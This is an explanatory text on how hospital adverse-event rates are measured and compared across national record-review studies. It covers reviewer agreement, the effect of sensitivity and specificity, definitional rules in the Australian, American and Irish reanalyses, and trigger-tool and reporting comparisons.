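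Kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that the reviewers achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For adverse events this is (0.893 − 0.726) / (1 − 0.726), or 0.61. Brennan and colleagues call this good reliability.

The same teams agreed even more often about negligence. Both found it in four records and neither found it in 293, so they agreed on 297 of the 318, or 93.4 per cent. But team A found negligence in only 13 records and team B in only 16. If they had picked that many records at random, they would still have agreed on about 290, or 91.3 per cent, almost always because neither had picked the record. They actually agreed on only about seven more than that, out of a possible 28. Kappa is (0.934 − 0.913) / (1 − 0.913), or 0.24.

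Agreement can therefore be high and kappa low when one answer is much more common than the other. If each team had found negligence in half of the records, 93 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.87. *Reliability of medical audit in quality assessment of medical care* reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.2 to 0.6 among physicians reviewing the records of cardiac patients. It advises caution in comparing such figures between settings, because they depend on how common each answer is.

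Rarity does not explain the low agreement on negligence, however. Of the 25 records in which at least one team found negligence, both teams found it in only four. For adverse events, both teams found one in 35 of 69 records. Brennan and colleagues reply that the disagreement was largely about degree. When they counted any evidence of negligence, instead of requiring better than even odds, kappa rose to 0.49. They add that budget and time limited the test to two teams, and that a pilot with many more pairs of physicians had shown higher agreement on negligence.

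| Study | Doctors per record | How they settled a disagreement | Kappa, adverse events | Kappa, fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 2 | A supervising physician reviewed the record | 0.61 | 0.24 (negligence) |
| Australia | 2 | A third doctor joined them to reach a consensus | 0.55 | 0.33 (preventability) |
| Utah and Colorado | 1 | None could arise in the main review | 0.40 to 0.41 | 0.19 to 0.23 (negligent adverse events) |
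| Britain, pilot | 1 | Assessors discussed difficult points | None | None |

In all three studies that measured agreement, doctors agreed less about fault than about whether an adverse event had occurred. Judging preventability instead of negligence may have helped slightly in Australia, but the two doctors gave the same grade of preventability (none, low or high) in only 58 per cent of cases.

The Australians also calculated kappa for the separate steps. It was 0.43 for whether there was an injury at all, 0.49 for whether the injury had caused disability or a longer stay, and 0.42 for the causation score in three groups. Doctors who read the same record often disagreed about whether there was an injury, as well as about whether care had caused it. They agreed best on fractures and on injuries related to childbirth.

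### How much depended on the reviewer

Kappa does not measure whether some doctors find more adverse events than others. *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (Localio, Weaver and colleagues, 1996) examined this using 7,533 pairs of reviews by 127 physicians in the New York study. The two physicians disagreed extremely in 971 cases (12.9 per cent), so scores just either side of the cut-off at 4 cannot explain all the disagreement. Both found an adverse event in only 757 cases (10 per cent). Physicians agreed most about wound infections and least about failures to diagnose or treat.

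The share of records with at least slight evidence of an adverse event ranged across physicians from 9.9 per cent to 43.7 per cent. Localio and colleagues standardised these figures to the whole sample, so the range should not simply reflect which records each physician happened to receive. The highest figure is more than four times the lowest, about the same ratio as between the published Australian and New York rates. Chance must account for some of the spread, since the average physician contributed only about 119 reviews, but the differences were too large for chance to explain all of it. Physicians who had reviewed more records tended to agree more, which is an argument for using fewer reviewers and giving each more practice. But one unusually strict or lenient reviewer will move the rate much further in a small team than in a large one.

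In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012) had 30 American and Canadian physicians judge the same 319 summaries of poor outcomes after patients had left hospital. The physicians used the six-point scale with the usual cutoff of 4. One physician found adverse events in 7 per cent of the cases and another in 68 per cent. All 30 agreed that seven cases were not adverse events, but there was no case that all 30 considered one. The median kappa across all pairs of physicians was 0.26.

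The researchers could not predict which reviewers would be strict from their years since medical school, country of practice, experience of peer review, involvement in lawsuits or attitude to patient safety. None of these had a significant association with the scores, though a study of only 30 physicians could have missed a moderate effect. Still, an organiser has little reason to expect that choosing reviewers by credentials will make their judgements uniform. A better precaution is to give all reviewers some of the same records, compare how often each finds an adverse event, and divide the rest among them so that no hospital's results depend on one person's judgement.

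Reviewers of full records may agree more than the physicians in this experiment did. These physicians read short case reports rather than whole charts, and every case involved a poor outcome, so there were no uneventful cases on which they could easily agree.

### What reviewer error does to a rate

When reviewers disagree, some of them are wrong, but the disagreement does not show whether the final rate is too high or too low. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 records contain a true adverse event, and that the reviewers have a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 97 per cent. They find 32 of the 40 true events, but they also wrongly report an event in 3 per cent of the other 960 records, which adds about 29. They therefore report 61 adverse events, almost half of them false, and a rate of 6.1 per cent when the true rate is 4.0 per cent.

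The reviewers miss a fifth of the events but still report too many, because records without an event, where they can make a false report, outnumber records with one by 24 to 1. If specificity fell from 97 to 95 per cent, they would report 80 events, twice the true number. If sensitivity rose from 80 to 90 per cent instead, the total would go from 61 to 65. When harm is rare, small changes in specificity therefore affect the reported rate much more than small changes in sensitivity do.

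Whether reviewers overcount or undercount harm depends on how common it is. If 200 of the 1,000 records contained a true event, the same reviewers would find 160 and falsely report 24, for a total of 184, which is too low. With this sensitivity and specificity, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of about 13 per cent.

An investigator who knew both figures could work backwards to the true rate:

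true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first example, the formula gives (0.061 − 0.03) / 0.77, or 4.0 per cent. In practice nobody knows the doctors' sensitivity and specificity, because there is no better test to check their verdicts against. If we assumed a specificity of 95 per cent instead of 97, the same reported rate would be corrected to about 1.5 per cent, so a correction based on a guess could make the estimate less accurate.

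The first-stage screen prevents some false reports. If nurses passed on 260 of the 1,000 records, including all 40 true events, doctors with the same specificity could make false reports on only 220 records. They would report about 39 events, close to the true number. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the records nurses pass on contain the infections, readmissions and other signs most likely to mislead a doctor.

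In the duplicate review, team A found adverse events in 48 of the 318 records (15 per cent) and team B in 56 (18 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Brennan and colleagues defend their rate by arguing, rightly, that the similar totals suggest an accurate overall estimate, even if individual judgements were somewhat unreliable. The Doctors Company's *Institute of Medicine Report*, a critique from a malpractice insurer with an interest in the debate, correctly stresses that the second team did not identify the same set of events.

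The matching totals are good evidence that the New York rate did not depend on which of the two teams did the work, but much weaker evidence that the rate was right. In the hypothetical review, two teams with the same training and the same tendency to err would each report about 61 events, and both would be wrong by half. The New York teams worked from the same definitions, so they may well have shared such a tendency. The test also covered only two hospitals and two teams, whereas Localio and colleagues found wide differences across 127 physicians.

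Brennan and colleagues also argue that low reliability tends to hide differences between groups of patients, so the differences they did find are more likely to be real. For example, if one hospital had a true rate of 4 per cent and another 8 per cent, the hypothetical reviewers would report 6.1 and 9.2 per cent, and a twofold difference would shrink to about one and a half times. This holds only if the reviewers make errors at the same rates in both hospitals. If strict doctors reviewed one hospital's records and lenient doctors the other's, they could report different rates even if the true rates were the same.

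Reviewers' errors can partly cancel out in a rate, but not in the judgment of an individual patient's case. Localio and colleagues therefore warn that no-fault compensation and audits of individual performance will need some way to overcome disagreement among experts. Forster and colleagues used a latent class model to estimate how many reviewers would be enough. This statistical method infers from the pattern of verdicts how common true events are and how accurate each reviewer is. They estimated that an average reviewer had a sensitivity of 64 per cent and a specificity of 83 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure that a case was an adverse event, they needed at least three reviewers, and if there were only three, all had to agree.

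That answer applies to a set of cases of which nearly half were true adverse events, by the model's estimate. If only 4 per cent were, a case that three reviewers of the same accuracy all judged to be an adverse event would have about a 69 per cent probability of being one. The model also assumes that reviewers err independently. If most of them share a mistaken belief about what care can cause, the model will treat that belief as correct, and adding reviewers will not fix the error.

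## Deciding which events enter the rate

Two teams of doctors can agree about every injury and still publish different rates if they have different rules about which injuries to count. The five studies in the table used very similar forms, but their rates ranged from 2.9 to 16.6 per cent.

| Study | Year of care | Records reviewed | Published rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 1984 | 30,121 from 51 hospitals | 3.7% | Injuries that came to light during the sampled stay, including injuries from earlier care |
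| Utah and Colorado | 1992 | About 15,000 | 2.9% (3.2% in a later comparison) | New injuries in the year |
| Australia | 1992 | 14,179 from 28 hospitals | 16.6% | Admissions linked to an injury that happened before or during the stay, even if it came to light afterwards |
| London, pilot | 1998 | 1,014 from 2 hospitals | 10.8% | Patients with at least one injury (11.7 injuries per 100 patients) |
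| New Zealand | 1998 | 6,579 from 13 hospitals | 12.9% | Admissions linked to any injury that staff had recorded by the time of the review (11.2% if they recorded it during the stay) |

The two American rates are close. *Incidence and Types of Adverse Events and Negligent Care* (2000) concludes that injuries in Utah and Colorado resembled those in New York eight years earlier in frequency and type. The other three rates are roughly three to six times as high.

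The London study has two rates because some patients had more than one adverse event. Vincent and colleagues describe a 53-year-old man who came into hospital with leg ulcers. Staff did not treat the ulcers aggressively enough, the bone became infected, and he lost both legs below the knee. Staff also mismanaged his urinary catheter, which caused a separate injury. He counts once in the 10.8 per cent rate, which counts patients, and twice in the 11.7 per cent rate, which counts adverse events. Comparing one study's count of patients with another's count of injuries therefore produces a small difference unrelated to the care.

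### Before, during and after the sampled stay

Care often injures a patient in one hospital stay and nobody notices until a later one. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 admissions in a year. In 40 of them, care injures the patient and staff notice before discharge. In another 20, care injures the patient but staff discover it only when the patient is readmitted. Care has caused 60 injuries, or 6 per 100 admissions, but 80 admissions, or 8 per cent, are linked to an injury because each late discovery involves two stays. Both figures are correct, but the lower one measures how often care causes an injury and the higher one measures how many admissions an injury affects.

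The New York investigators wanted to count the new injuries in the state, so they had to avoid counting any injury twice. They sorted the events their physicians found by when the injury happened and when it was discovered.

| When the injury happened | When it came to light | Events | Counted in the rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the sampled stay | During the sampled stay | 647 | Yes |
| During the sampled stay | In later outpatient care | 78 | No |
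| During the sampled stay | In a later hospital stay | 67 | No |
| In outpatient care before the sampled stay | During the sampled stay | 167 | Yes |
| In an earlier hospital stay | During the sampled stay | 319 | Yes |

The physicians found 1,278 events. Brennan and colleagues excluded the 145 that were discovered only after the sampled stay, which left 1,133 in the rate. Because each injury is discovered only once, it can enter the rate through only one admission under this rule. They reasoned that earlier injuries discovered during the sampled stays would make up for the injuries they missed by not looking ahead.

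The New York study could also have avoided double counting by tying each injury to the stay in which it happened. Over a whole state, the two methods should give similar totals, because an injury caused in one stay and discovered in another is counted once either way. Yet the physicians found 319 injuries from earlier hospital stays and only 67 that were discovered in later ones, most likely because a hospital record covers the patient's past but contains little about what happened next, especially if the patient went to another hospital. The study's rule of counting injuries by when they were discovered was therefore better for these records. Counting by when the injury happened would have given 792 events, or 2.6 per cent of the records before weighting, compared with 3.8 per cent under the study's rule.

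The rule also means that the published New York figure of 3.7 per cent measures how often injuries from any medical care came to light in the state's hospitals, which is slightly different from how often those hospitals injured their patients. The 167 injuries from outpatient care make up 15 per cent of the events in the rate, although no hospital caused them. The man whose physician missed his colon cancer had the kind of injury that would fall into this group. The rate leaves out the 78 hospital injuries that came to light in outpatient care.

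Even so, counting all 1,278 events would have raised the unweighted rate to only 4.2 per cent, so leaving out late discoveries explains little of why New York's rate was so far below Australia's.

The Australian investigators counted an injury if it happened during the sampled stay or was a continuing reason for that stay. About 49 per cent of the injuries they counted had happened before the sampled admission, 39 per cent happened and were discovered during it, and 12 per cent happened during it but were discovered later. About 17 per cent had happened before 1992, the year they sampled. For example, a 1992 admission for a hip replacement that failed in 1990 would count.

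Under this rule, an injury that put a patient in hospital three times could count in any of the three admissions. That is reasonable for a study of the burden injuries place on hospitals, but it overstates the number of separate injuries. To estimate national totals, the Australian investigators assumed that there were 80 separate injuries for every 100 affected admissions. They calculated that their 16.6 per cent corresponded to about 13 injuries per 100 admissions on New York's measure. This correction narrows the 13-point gap between the two studies by about 3.5 percentage points.

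In New Zealand, Davis and colleagues published a rate under each rule. Their prevalence of 12.9 per cent covers all 850 injuries that were linked to a sampled admission and that a health professional had recorded by the time of the fieldwork, which ended in 2000. Their incidence of 11.2 per cent covers only the 735 recorded during the sampled admission. The second rule is close to New York's, but it still gives a rate three times as high.

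The researchers also recorded where each injury happened. Nearly a fifth happened outside public hospitals, including 6.4 per cent in doctors' rooms, 5.3 per cent in patients' homes and 3.8 per cent in rest homes. When they counted only preventable injuries that happened in hospital, the share of admissions with an injury fell to 6.3 per cent, about half the rate for all injuries. The lower figure would be more useful for deciding how much to spend on hospital safety, and the higher one for planning hospital beds.

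### Five differences between two similar studies

The Australian study and the Utah and Colorado study are well suited to comparison because both examined care in 1992 and drew samples of similar size. In *A comparison of iatrogenic injury studies in Australia and the USA I* (Thomas, Studdert and colleagues, 2000), investigators from both teams compared their methods and then reanalysed the Australian data by the American rules. ("Iatrogenic" means caused by medical care.) They found five important differences.

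One difference between the Australian study and the Utah and Colorado study was in the screening, before any doctor had seen the record. Australian nurses passed on every record that documented a link to a previous admission. In Utah and Colorado, the earlier admission had to fall within a time limit that depended on the patient's age. A limit like this keeps many old injuries from reaching the doctors. In Australia, about a tenth of the adverse events had happened more than 12 months before the sampled admission.

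The Australians also accepted weaker evidence that care had caused the injury. *The Irish National Adverse Events Study (INAES)* (Rafter, Hickey and colleagues, 2016) later reconstructed the Australian rule with a cutoff of 2 on the six-point causation scale, where most studies use 4. With the lower cutoff, an injury can count toward the rate even if the doctor who read the record thought the disease was a more likely cause.

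The Australian study also had two doctors review each record, while the Utah and Colorado study had one. Judging by how often the Australian pairs disagreed, one doctor chosen at random from each pair would have found about 2,135 adverse events, or 15.1 per cent of admissions. The second doctor and the discussion of disagreements therefore account for about 1.5 percentage points of the published rate of 16.6 per cent.

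The Australian and American studies had different timing rules, much as the Australian and New York studies did. The Australian study counted every adverse event associated with the sampled admission, while the American study counted only those that went into an estimate of the year's new injuries. The Australian study also included some types of event that the American study left out. Leaving out a type of event lowers the rate, no matter how certain the doctors are that care caused the injury.

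When Thomas and colleagues applied the American methods to the Australian data, the count fell from 2,353 to 1,499 and the rate from 16.6 to 10.6 per cent. The American rate in the same comparison was 3.2 per cent, compared with the published 2.9. The difference in methods thus accounts for almost half of the gap between the two rates, which shrank from 13.7 to 7.4 percentage points. The Australian rate was still 3.3 times the American one, down from 5.7 times.

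Most of the 854 Australian injuries dropped in the recount were presumably real complications, but they were old, had a doubtful cause, or belonged to a type that the American study did not count. Dropping them did not show that they were mistakes. *Patient safety*, a 2002 editorial about Australia and England, says that investigators had re-examined the 16.6 per cent and that "the best estimate is probably nearer 10%", very similar to the English figure. This treats the lower rate as a correction of the higher one, but the two rest on different rules about which injuries to count. The similarity to London's 10.8 per cent is also weak evidence that the countries were alike, since the London pilot covered only four specialties in two hospitals and nobody had recounted its injuries under the American rules.

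### The threefold gap that remained

Thomas and colleagues suggest two explanations for the difference that remained after the recount. Care may have been worse in Australia, or the two countries may have differed in what staff wrote in the records or in how reviewers behaved. In *A Comparison of Iatrogenic Injury Studies in Australia and the USA II*, Runciman, Webb and colleagues (2000) investigated further by sorting all the adverse events from both studies into 98 descriptive categories and comparing how often each kind occurred in each country.

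The two countries had almost the same rate of serious injury. In both studies, adverse events led to death in 0.3 per cent of admissions and to major disability in 1.7 per cent. They led to minor disability in 8.4 per cent of Australian admissions but only 1.3 per cent of American ones, and that difference of 7.1 percentage points accounts for nearly all of the remaining gap.

The match on serious injuries is unlikely to be due to chance. In a sample of about 14,000 admissions, 1.7 per cent is about 240 cases, enough to make a threefold difference obvious. The deaths are a weaker test, because 0.3 per cent is only about 43 cases in each country. The true death rates could differ by as much as half without it being detectable in these samples, but a threefold difference is very unlikely.

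The two studies differed greatly in some of the minor categories. The Australian study had 36 events involving pain, compared with three in the American study. It also had 41 pressure injuries, the sores that develop when a patient lies too long in one position, compared with one in the American study.

In one Australian case, an 87-year-old woman had surgery for a hip problem, and five days later staff noticed sores on both her heels. Nobody had documented any care to prevent them. The sores needed daily dressings, she stayed in hospital for 39 days in all, and a community nurse was still dressing them after she went home. The Australian reviewers called this a highly preventable adverse event. It also fits the written American definition, because her stay was longer and she left with a disability. But a doctor who has just been thinking about lawsuits may see such sores as part of being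 old and ill in hospital, and never ask whether they meet the definition.

Runciman and colleagues infer that this is largely what happened. The Australian investigators wanted to measure the burden of injuries on patients and hospitals, so their reviewers had reason to record anything that lengthened a hospital stay. The American investigators were interested in liability and compensation, so their reviewers concentrated on injuries that might lead to a claim. Both groups would notice a death or a paralysed arm. They would differ most over common, minor injuries that rarely lead to lawsuits, which is where the data differ most.

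The pressure injuries are the best evidence for this reading. It is very hard to believe that only one patient in about 15,000 American admissions developed a sore that prolonged the stay or remained at discharge. Either the reviewers passed over these injuries or the staff did not record them in a way the reviewers could use.

Worse care in Australia is harder to reconcile with the equal rates of death and major disability. If Australian hospitals had been three times as careless in general, they should have killed and disabled more of their patients. But the comparison can't rule out that they were worse at tasks where mistakes mostly cause minor harm, such as turning patients in bed, controlling pain and keeping wounds clean, while their surgeons and anaesthetists were as good as the American ones.

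Differences in how long hospitals keep their patients could have a similar effect. An injury with no lasting disability counts only if it prolongs the stay. A hospital that sends patients with minor infections home early, with nurse visits, will count fewer of those infections as adverse events than one that keeps patients in until the infection clears. The rates would differ even if the care were equally good and the reviewers equally strict.

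These explanations are difficult to separate because Australian doctors read only Australian records and American doctors read only American ones. It would have helped if both teams had read the same 500 records from Australia and 500 from Utah and Colorado. If the Australian doctors had found three times as many injuries as the American doctors in both sets, the reviewers would explain the gap. If both teams had found three times as many injuries in the Australian set as in the American one, the explanation would be the care, the length of stay or the record-keeping, and investigators would need other evidence, such as examining patients directly, to tell which.

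Researchers cannot safely compare countries just by looking only at serious injuries, because the rates of serious injury matched closely only after the recount. In the published results, 3.0 per cent of Australian admissions involved an adverse event that led to permanent disability or death. The figure for New York, calculated from its state totals, is about 0.7 per cent. The Australian rate was therefore about four times New York's, almost as large a ratio as for injuries of all kinds.

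The rules can greatly change the number of deaths counted. The original Australian analysis linked 0.8 per cent of admissions to an adverse event that ended in death, from which the investigators estimated 18,000 such deaths a year in Australia. The comparison with Utah and Colorado used a rate of 0.3 per cent, which would give about 8,500 deaths for the same 2.82 million admissions. This second figure is rough, because the comparison may have classified some deaths differently. A fall of this size is still plausible, because rules about timing and doubtful causation apply to patients with several earlier admissions and more than one possible cause of death, and patients who die in hospital are often very ill and fit this description.

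### Several definitions applied to the same Irish records

Rafter and colleagues avoided the problem of different reviewers by applying several countries' rules to one set of verdicts. They reviewed 1,574 adult admissions from 2009 at eight Irish hospitals, one large and one small in each of four regions. Three doctors carried out the second stage, one to a record, and found 247 adverse events in 211 admissions. The researchers had oversampled surgical patients, so half the sample had undergone a surgical procedure, compared with about a quarter of patients nationally. Weighting to correct for this lowered the share of admissions with an adverse event from 13.4 to 12.2 per cent.

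An injury counted toward that rate only if it came from care at the hospital of the sampled stay and had a causation score of at least 4. It also had to happen during the stay or in the 12 months before it, and be discovered during the stay or in the 12 months after it. The researchers then changed these conditions and recalculated the rate.

| Rule | Share of admissions | 95% confidence interval |
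|---|---|---|
| The Irish study's own rule | 12.2% | 9.5 to 15.5% |
| Leave out injuries that came to light after the stay | 9.4% | 7.4 to 11.9% |
| Leave out injuries that happened before the stay | 8.6% | 6.7 to 10.9% |
| Add injuries from care outside the hospital | 14.6% | 11.6 to 18.3% |
| Accept a causation score of 2 or more | 14.5% | 11.3 to 18.4% |
| Add outside care and accept a score of 2 or more | 17.0% | 13.4 to 21.3% |

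The highest rate is twice the lowest. The differences come from the rule, because the patients and the doctors' verdicts were the same in every row. Many of the confidence intervals overlap, but they show how much each rate might vary with a different sample of patients, and every row used the same sample.

The last row uses the rule that Rafter and colleagues attribute to the Australian study, and gives an Irish rate of 17.0 per cent, almost the same as the Australian rate of 16.6. Irish hospitals looked about a quarter safer than Australian ones on the headline figures, but that difference disappears when the same rule is used for both.

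Leaving out injuries discovered after the stay, as the New York investigators did, lowers the Irish rate to 9.4 per cent, which is still two and a half times New York's. The true gap is probably wider, because New York also counted injuries from outpatient care and from other hospitals, which the 9.4 per cent excludes. As in the Australian recount, changing the rules removes a good part of the difference from the American studies but leaves a rate about three times as high.

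The Irish figures also support the argument behind New York's timing rule. Of the Irish events, 27.7 per cent happened before the sampled stay and 23.5 per cent were discovered after it. These shares are much closer than New York's were, probably because the Irish reviewers looked 12 months in each direction and considered only one hospital's care. With this more balanced search, the two ways of avoiding double counting gave similar rates, 10.9 per 100 admissions when injuries were counted by when they were discovered and 10.3 when they were counted by the stay in which they happened.

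Rafter and colleagues call the second of these figures their incidence. In New Zealand, incidence covered the injuries that staff recorded during the sampled stay, including those that had happened earlier. The Irish incidence leaves out the earlier injuries and includes those that were discovered later. The New Zealand incidence of 11.2 and the Irish incidence of 10.3 therefore cover different groups of injuries. The New Zealand figure is also a percentage of admissions, while the Irish one counts every injury.

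The match between Ireland and Australia is partly luck, because the two studies covered different patients. The Irish researchers left out children, most obstetric patients and anyone who went home within 24 hours, all of whom tend to have fewer adverse events. In New Zealand, children under 15 made up 20.5 per cent of admissions but 12.0 per cent of adverse events, and pregnancy and childbirth accounted for 11.2 per cent of admissions but 6.6 per cent of events. Removing both groups from the count would raise the New Zealand rate from 12.9 to about 15.4 per cent. The most comparable Irish figure, which also includes events from care outside the hospital, is 14.6 per cent.

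Rafter and colleagues could not test the effect of a reviewer's sense of purpose, because the same three doctors made all the judgments under the same instructions. Their recalculation shows that changing the definitions alone can double a rate. The published rates differ by a factor of almost six, so differences in screening, reviewers and hospitals must account for the rest of the difference.

### What a comparable rate has to state

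The Irish rate needs several qualifications. In 2009, 12.2 per cent of adult admissions to Irish acute public hospitals involved at least one injury that prolonged the stay, left a disability at discharge or contributed to death. An injury counted only if one trained doctor judged that care at the same hospital had more likely than not caused it. It also had to occur during the stay or up to 12 months earlier, and be discovered no more than 12 months later. The figure excludes psychiatric and most obstetric admissions, transfers from other hospitals, and stays of under 24 hours unless the patient died.

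Every part of this description can change the rate. In the examples above, excluding injuries from before the stay would take 30 per cent off the rate, and including care elsewhere would add 20 per cent. Without the list of excluded patients, a reader could not tell that New Zealand's 12.9 per cent and Ireland's 12.2 per cent refer to quite different populations.

A published rate also needs a breakdown by severity. Runciman and colleagues could tell which injuries accounted for the gap between Australia and the United States only because both studies had graded disability. From the totals alone, a reader would have concluded that Australian care was three times as dangerous, and could not have learned that serious injuries were equally common in both countries.

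The instructions and training that reviewers received also belong in the report. The contrast between burden and liability is not part of the definition of an adverse event, so two studies could print identical definitions while their reviewers looked for different things. Publishing example cases with the verdict on each, as the New York and Australian investigators did, helps readers see what reviewers were looking for, because borderline examples show the threshold more clearly than a general definition does. It would be particularly useful to include a few minor injuries, since reviewers seem to differ most over those.

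Investigators should also keep the timing and causation score of each injury, because no description can cover every comparison that someone will later want to make. Reviewers had recorded these details in both of the following cases, so Thomas and colleagues could recount the Australian events, and Rafter and colleagues could produce six rates from one review.

Combining published rates does not produce a benchmark for a hospital that has its own definition of an adverse event. De Vries, Ramrattan and colleagues (2008), in *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events*, reviewed eight studies with a total of 74,485 records and found a median rate of 9.2 per cent. That median depends on how many of the studies used narrow rules and how many used broad ones. The range of rates is wider when the criteria for what counts are looser. *The incidence and cost of adverse events in Victorian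 hospitals 2003–04* gives international rates, "variously defined", from 3.7 to 45.8 per cent of admissions.

Rates are better compared by repeating a study with the same rules. *The Irish National Adverse Event Study-2 (INAES-2)* (2021) found adverse events in 14 per cent of admissions in 2015, compared with 12.2 per cent in 2009, and describes the level as stable. The new figure is within the confidence interval of the old one, so the increase could easily be due to chance. If the researchers had also changed the causation threshold, an apparent rise of that size would be impossible to interpret, because changing the threshold alone moved the 2009 rate from 12.2 to 14.5 per cent.

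## Checking what the review missed

A chart reviewer can find an injury only if someone wrote down enough about it. If a nurse doesn't note a fall, or a patient develops an infection at home and sees a different doctor, the hospital's file contains no evidence for the reviewer to find. Reviewers also overlook some injuries that the file does describe. Investigators therefore tend to treat their rates as minimums. This is safe only if most of the injuries they counted were really caused by care, because wrongly blaming care for an injury raises the rate.

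Rereading records that nurses had passed over, as researchers did in Australia, cannot reveal an injury that nobody recorded. To find such injuries, researchers have to look for harm in the same patients using another method. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, a systematic review, notes that researchers widely accept record review as the "gold standard" and that one method may miss an event that another identifies.

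Runciman and colleagues say that wound infections are under-reported three- to fourfold, and that fewer than a tenth of adverse drug events would meet the definition used in Utah and Colorado. A review should have counted the missed infections, but that definition excludes most of the drug events however carefully the reviewers read. For example, a drug rash that clears up with treatment before the patient goes home is an injury, but it isn't counted because it neither prolongs the stay nor leaves a disability.

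### Doctors' own reports

*Physician reporting compared with medical-record review to identify adverse medical events* (O'Neil, Petersen and colleagues, 1993) used two methods on all 3,146 admissions to the medical service of an American teaching hospital over four months. Doctors in training reported adverse events through the hospital's e-mail system as they worked. Separately, a team reviewed the records using a two-stage process like the Harvard study's.

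The doctors reported 89 adverse events and the record review found 85, but only 41 patients appeared on both lists. If each patient had one event, the two methods together found 133, and the record review missed 48 of them, or 36 per cent.

Some injuries must have escaped both methods. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same calculation gives a rough total here. The record review found 41 of the 89 events that doctors reported, or 46 per cent. If it was equally good at finding events that doctors did not report, then its 85 events were also 46 per cent of the total:

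total = (89 × 85) / 41 ≈ 185

That would be 5.9 per cent of admissions, compared with 2.7 per cent from the record review alone.

The calculation assumes that events doctors reported were as likely to turn up in the chart as events they didn't report. Dramatic injuries are probably easy to find both ways, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate would be too high if each method were good at finding injuries that the other missed. There is some evidence of this, because 62.5 per cent of the doctors' events were preventable, compared with 32 per cent of those from the records. (62.5 per cent is exactly 30 out of 48, so these figures almost certainly cover only the events that one method found and the other missed.) A doctor on the ward may know that a colleague forgot to order a test, while the chart records only that the patient got worse.

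The reports cost about $15,000 and the record review about $54,000. O'Neil and colleagues conclude that self-reporting uncovers as many events for less money, which is a good reason to use it to find problems worth fixing. It is less suitable for measuring a rate, because the count would fall if doctors lost interest in reporting, even if patients were no safer.

### Claims and hospital files

In 1990, Brennan and colleagues also checked record review against hospitals' litigation files and risk-management files, which cover incidents that might lead to a claim. Neale and Woloshynowych cite this check and the one by O'Neil and colleagues when they say that record review misses up to 20 per cent of adverse events. That figure looks optimistic beside the 36 per cent that the record review missed in the comparison with doctors' reports. Litigation files are also likely to hold the more serious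 cases, so checking against them gives little indication of how many minor injuries a review misses.

In the third paper from the Harvard study, *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, Localio, Lawthers and colleagues (1991) matched the New York sample with statewide data on malpractice claims. They found 47 claims among the 30,195 patients whose records the team located on its first visits, and four more among 580 records it located later. Reviewers had judged that 280 patients in the sample were injured by negligence. Only eight of them had filed a claim, or 1.5 per cent after weighting (confidence interval 0 to 3.2 per cent).

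Statewide, there were about 7.6 negligent injuries for each claim. Most of the claims matched no negligent injury, so fewer than 13 per cent (1 in 7.6) of negligent injuries led to a claim.

These unmatched claims, about 40 in the sample, are a poor test of what the review missed, because a claim is only an allegation and the match cannot show how many were valid. They may reveal no missed injuries, but if all of them were valid, the reviewers had recognised only about a sixth of the negligent injuries over which patients sued. The New York reviewers probably did miss some, given how poorly they agreed about negligence.

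### The trigger tool

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit organisation, developed the Global Trigger Tool in 2003 to make it practical for hospitals to review their own records. Staff draw a random sample of charts from completed stays. Two or three reviewers, usually nurses or pharmacists, check the discharge codes, discharge summary, medications, laboratory results, operation records and notes. The institute's guidance limits them to about 20 minutes per chart, so they search each chart rather than read it in full.

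Reviewers look for triggers, which are entries on a fixed list that often accompany an injury, such as an order to stop a drug, an abnormal laboratory result or the use of an antidote. A trigger is only a reason to look further. For example, if a nurse gave a drug that reverses the effects of opioids, the reviewer checks the notes from that hour. The reviewer counts it as harm if the patient had been given too much morphine and was barely breathing, but not if the doctor was only testing whether opioids explained the patient's drowsiness and found that they didn't. A physician then examines the findings and signs them off.

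The reviewers also grade each injury on a scale adapted from an index of medication errors. Its levels A to D cover errors that harmed nobody, and levels E to I run from temporary harm to death. The trigger tool's definition is much broader than the Harvard one because level E includes injuries that needed treatment but caused no lasting disability or extra time in hospital.

In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) tried the tool on the records of 795 adult patients from three large American hospitals. They compared it with the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems and with the Patient Safety Indicators, a US government method that searches discharge codes for signs of injury. The same four non-physician reviewers and two physicians applied the trigger tool at all three hospitals.

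| Level | Harm to the patient | Trigger tool | Coded indicators | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Temporary, but needed treatment | 204 | 23 | 0 |
| F | Longer stay, readmission or a higher level of care | 124 | 7 | 2 |
| G | Permanent | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| H | Needed treatment to keep the patient alive | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| I | Contributed to death | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| All levels | | 354 | 35 | 4 |

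The voluntary reports contained only 1 per cent of the 393 known events, whereas doctors' reports in the study by O'Neil and colleagues had matched the record review. The most likely reason for the difference is that O'Neil and colleagues set up a special reporting channel and prompted the doctors to use it, while Classen and colleagues tested reporting as hospitals normally do it.

The three columns add up to 393, so either no two methods found the same event, or the investigators credited each event to only one method. If there was no overlap, the trigger tool missed 39 events, including four of the eight that contributed to a death. Classen and colleagues say that neither reports nor coded indicators seemed better at detecting severe events, but the indicators account for four of the eight events that contributed to a death and only a tenth of the temporary ones. These numbers are small,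 but they are a reason to keep using the other methods alongside chart review.

At one hospital, a physician-led team also reviewed every sampled patient's complete record, including care before and after the stay and the financial and administrative files. Measured against that review, the trigger tool had a sensitivity of 94.9 per cent for patients with at least one event, and a specificity of 100 per cent. The Patient Safety Indicators had a sensitivity of 5.8 per cent, and the hospital's reporting system had a sensitivity of 0 per cent. A broader set of discharge codes, the Utah/Missouri classification, had a sensitivity of 46.6 per cent and a specificity of 90.1 per cent.

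At those values, the broader codes would give an apparent rate of 22 per cent when the true rate was 33 per cent. Although 22 per cent is believable, almost a third of the patients counted would have had no adverse event, and the count would miss more than half of the injured patients.

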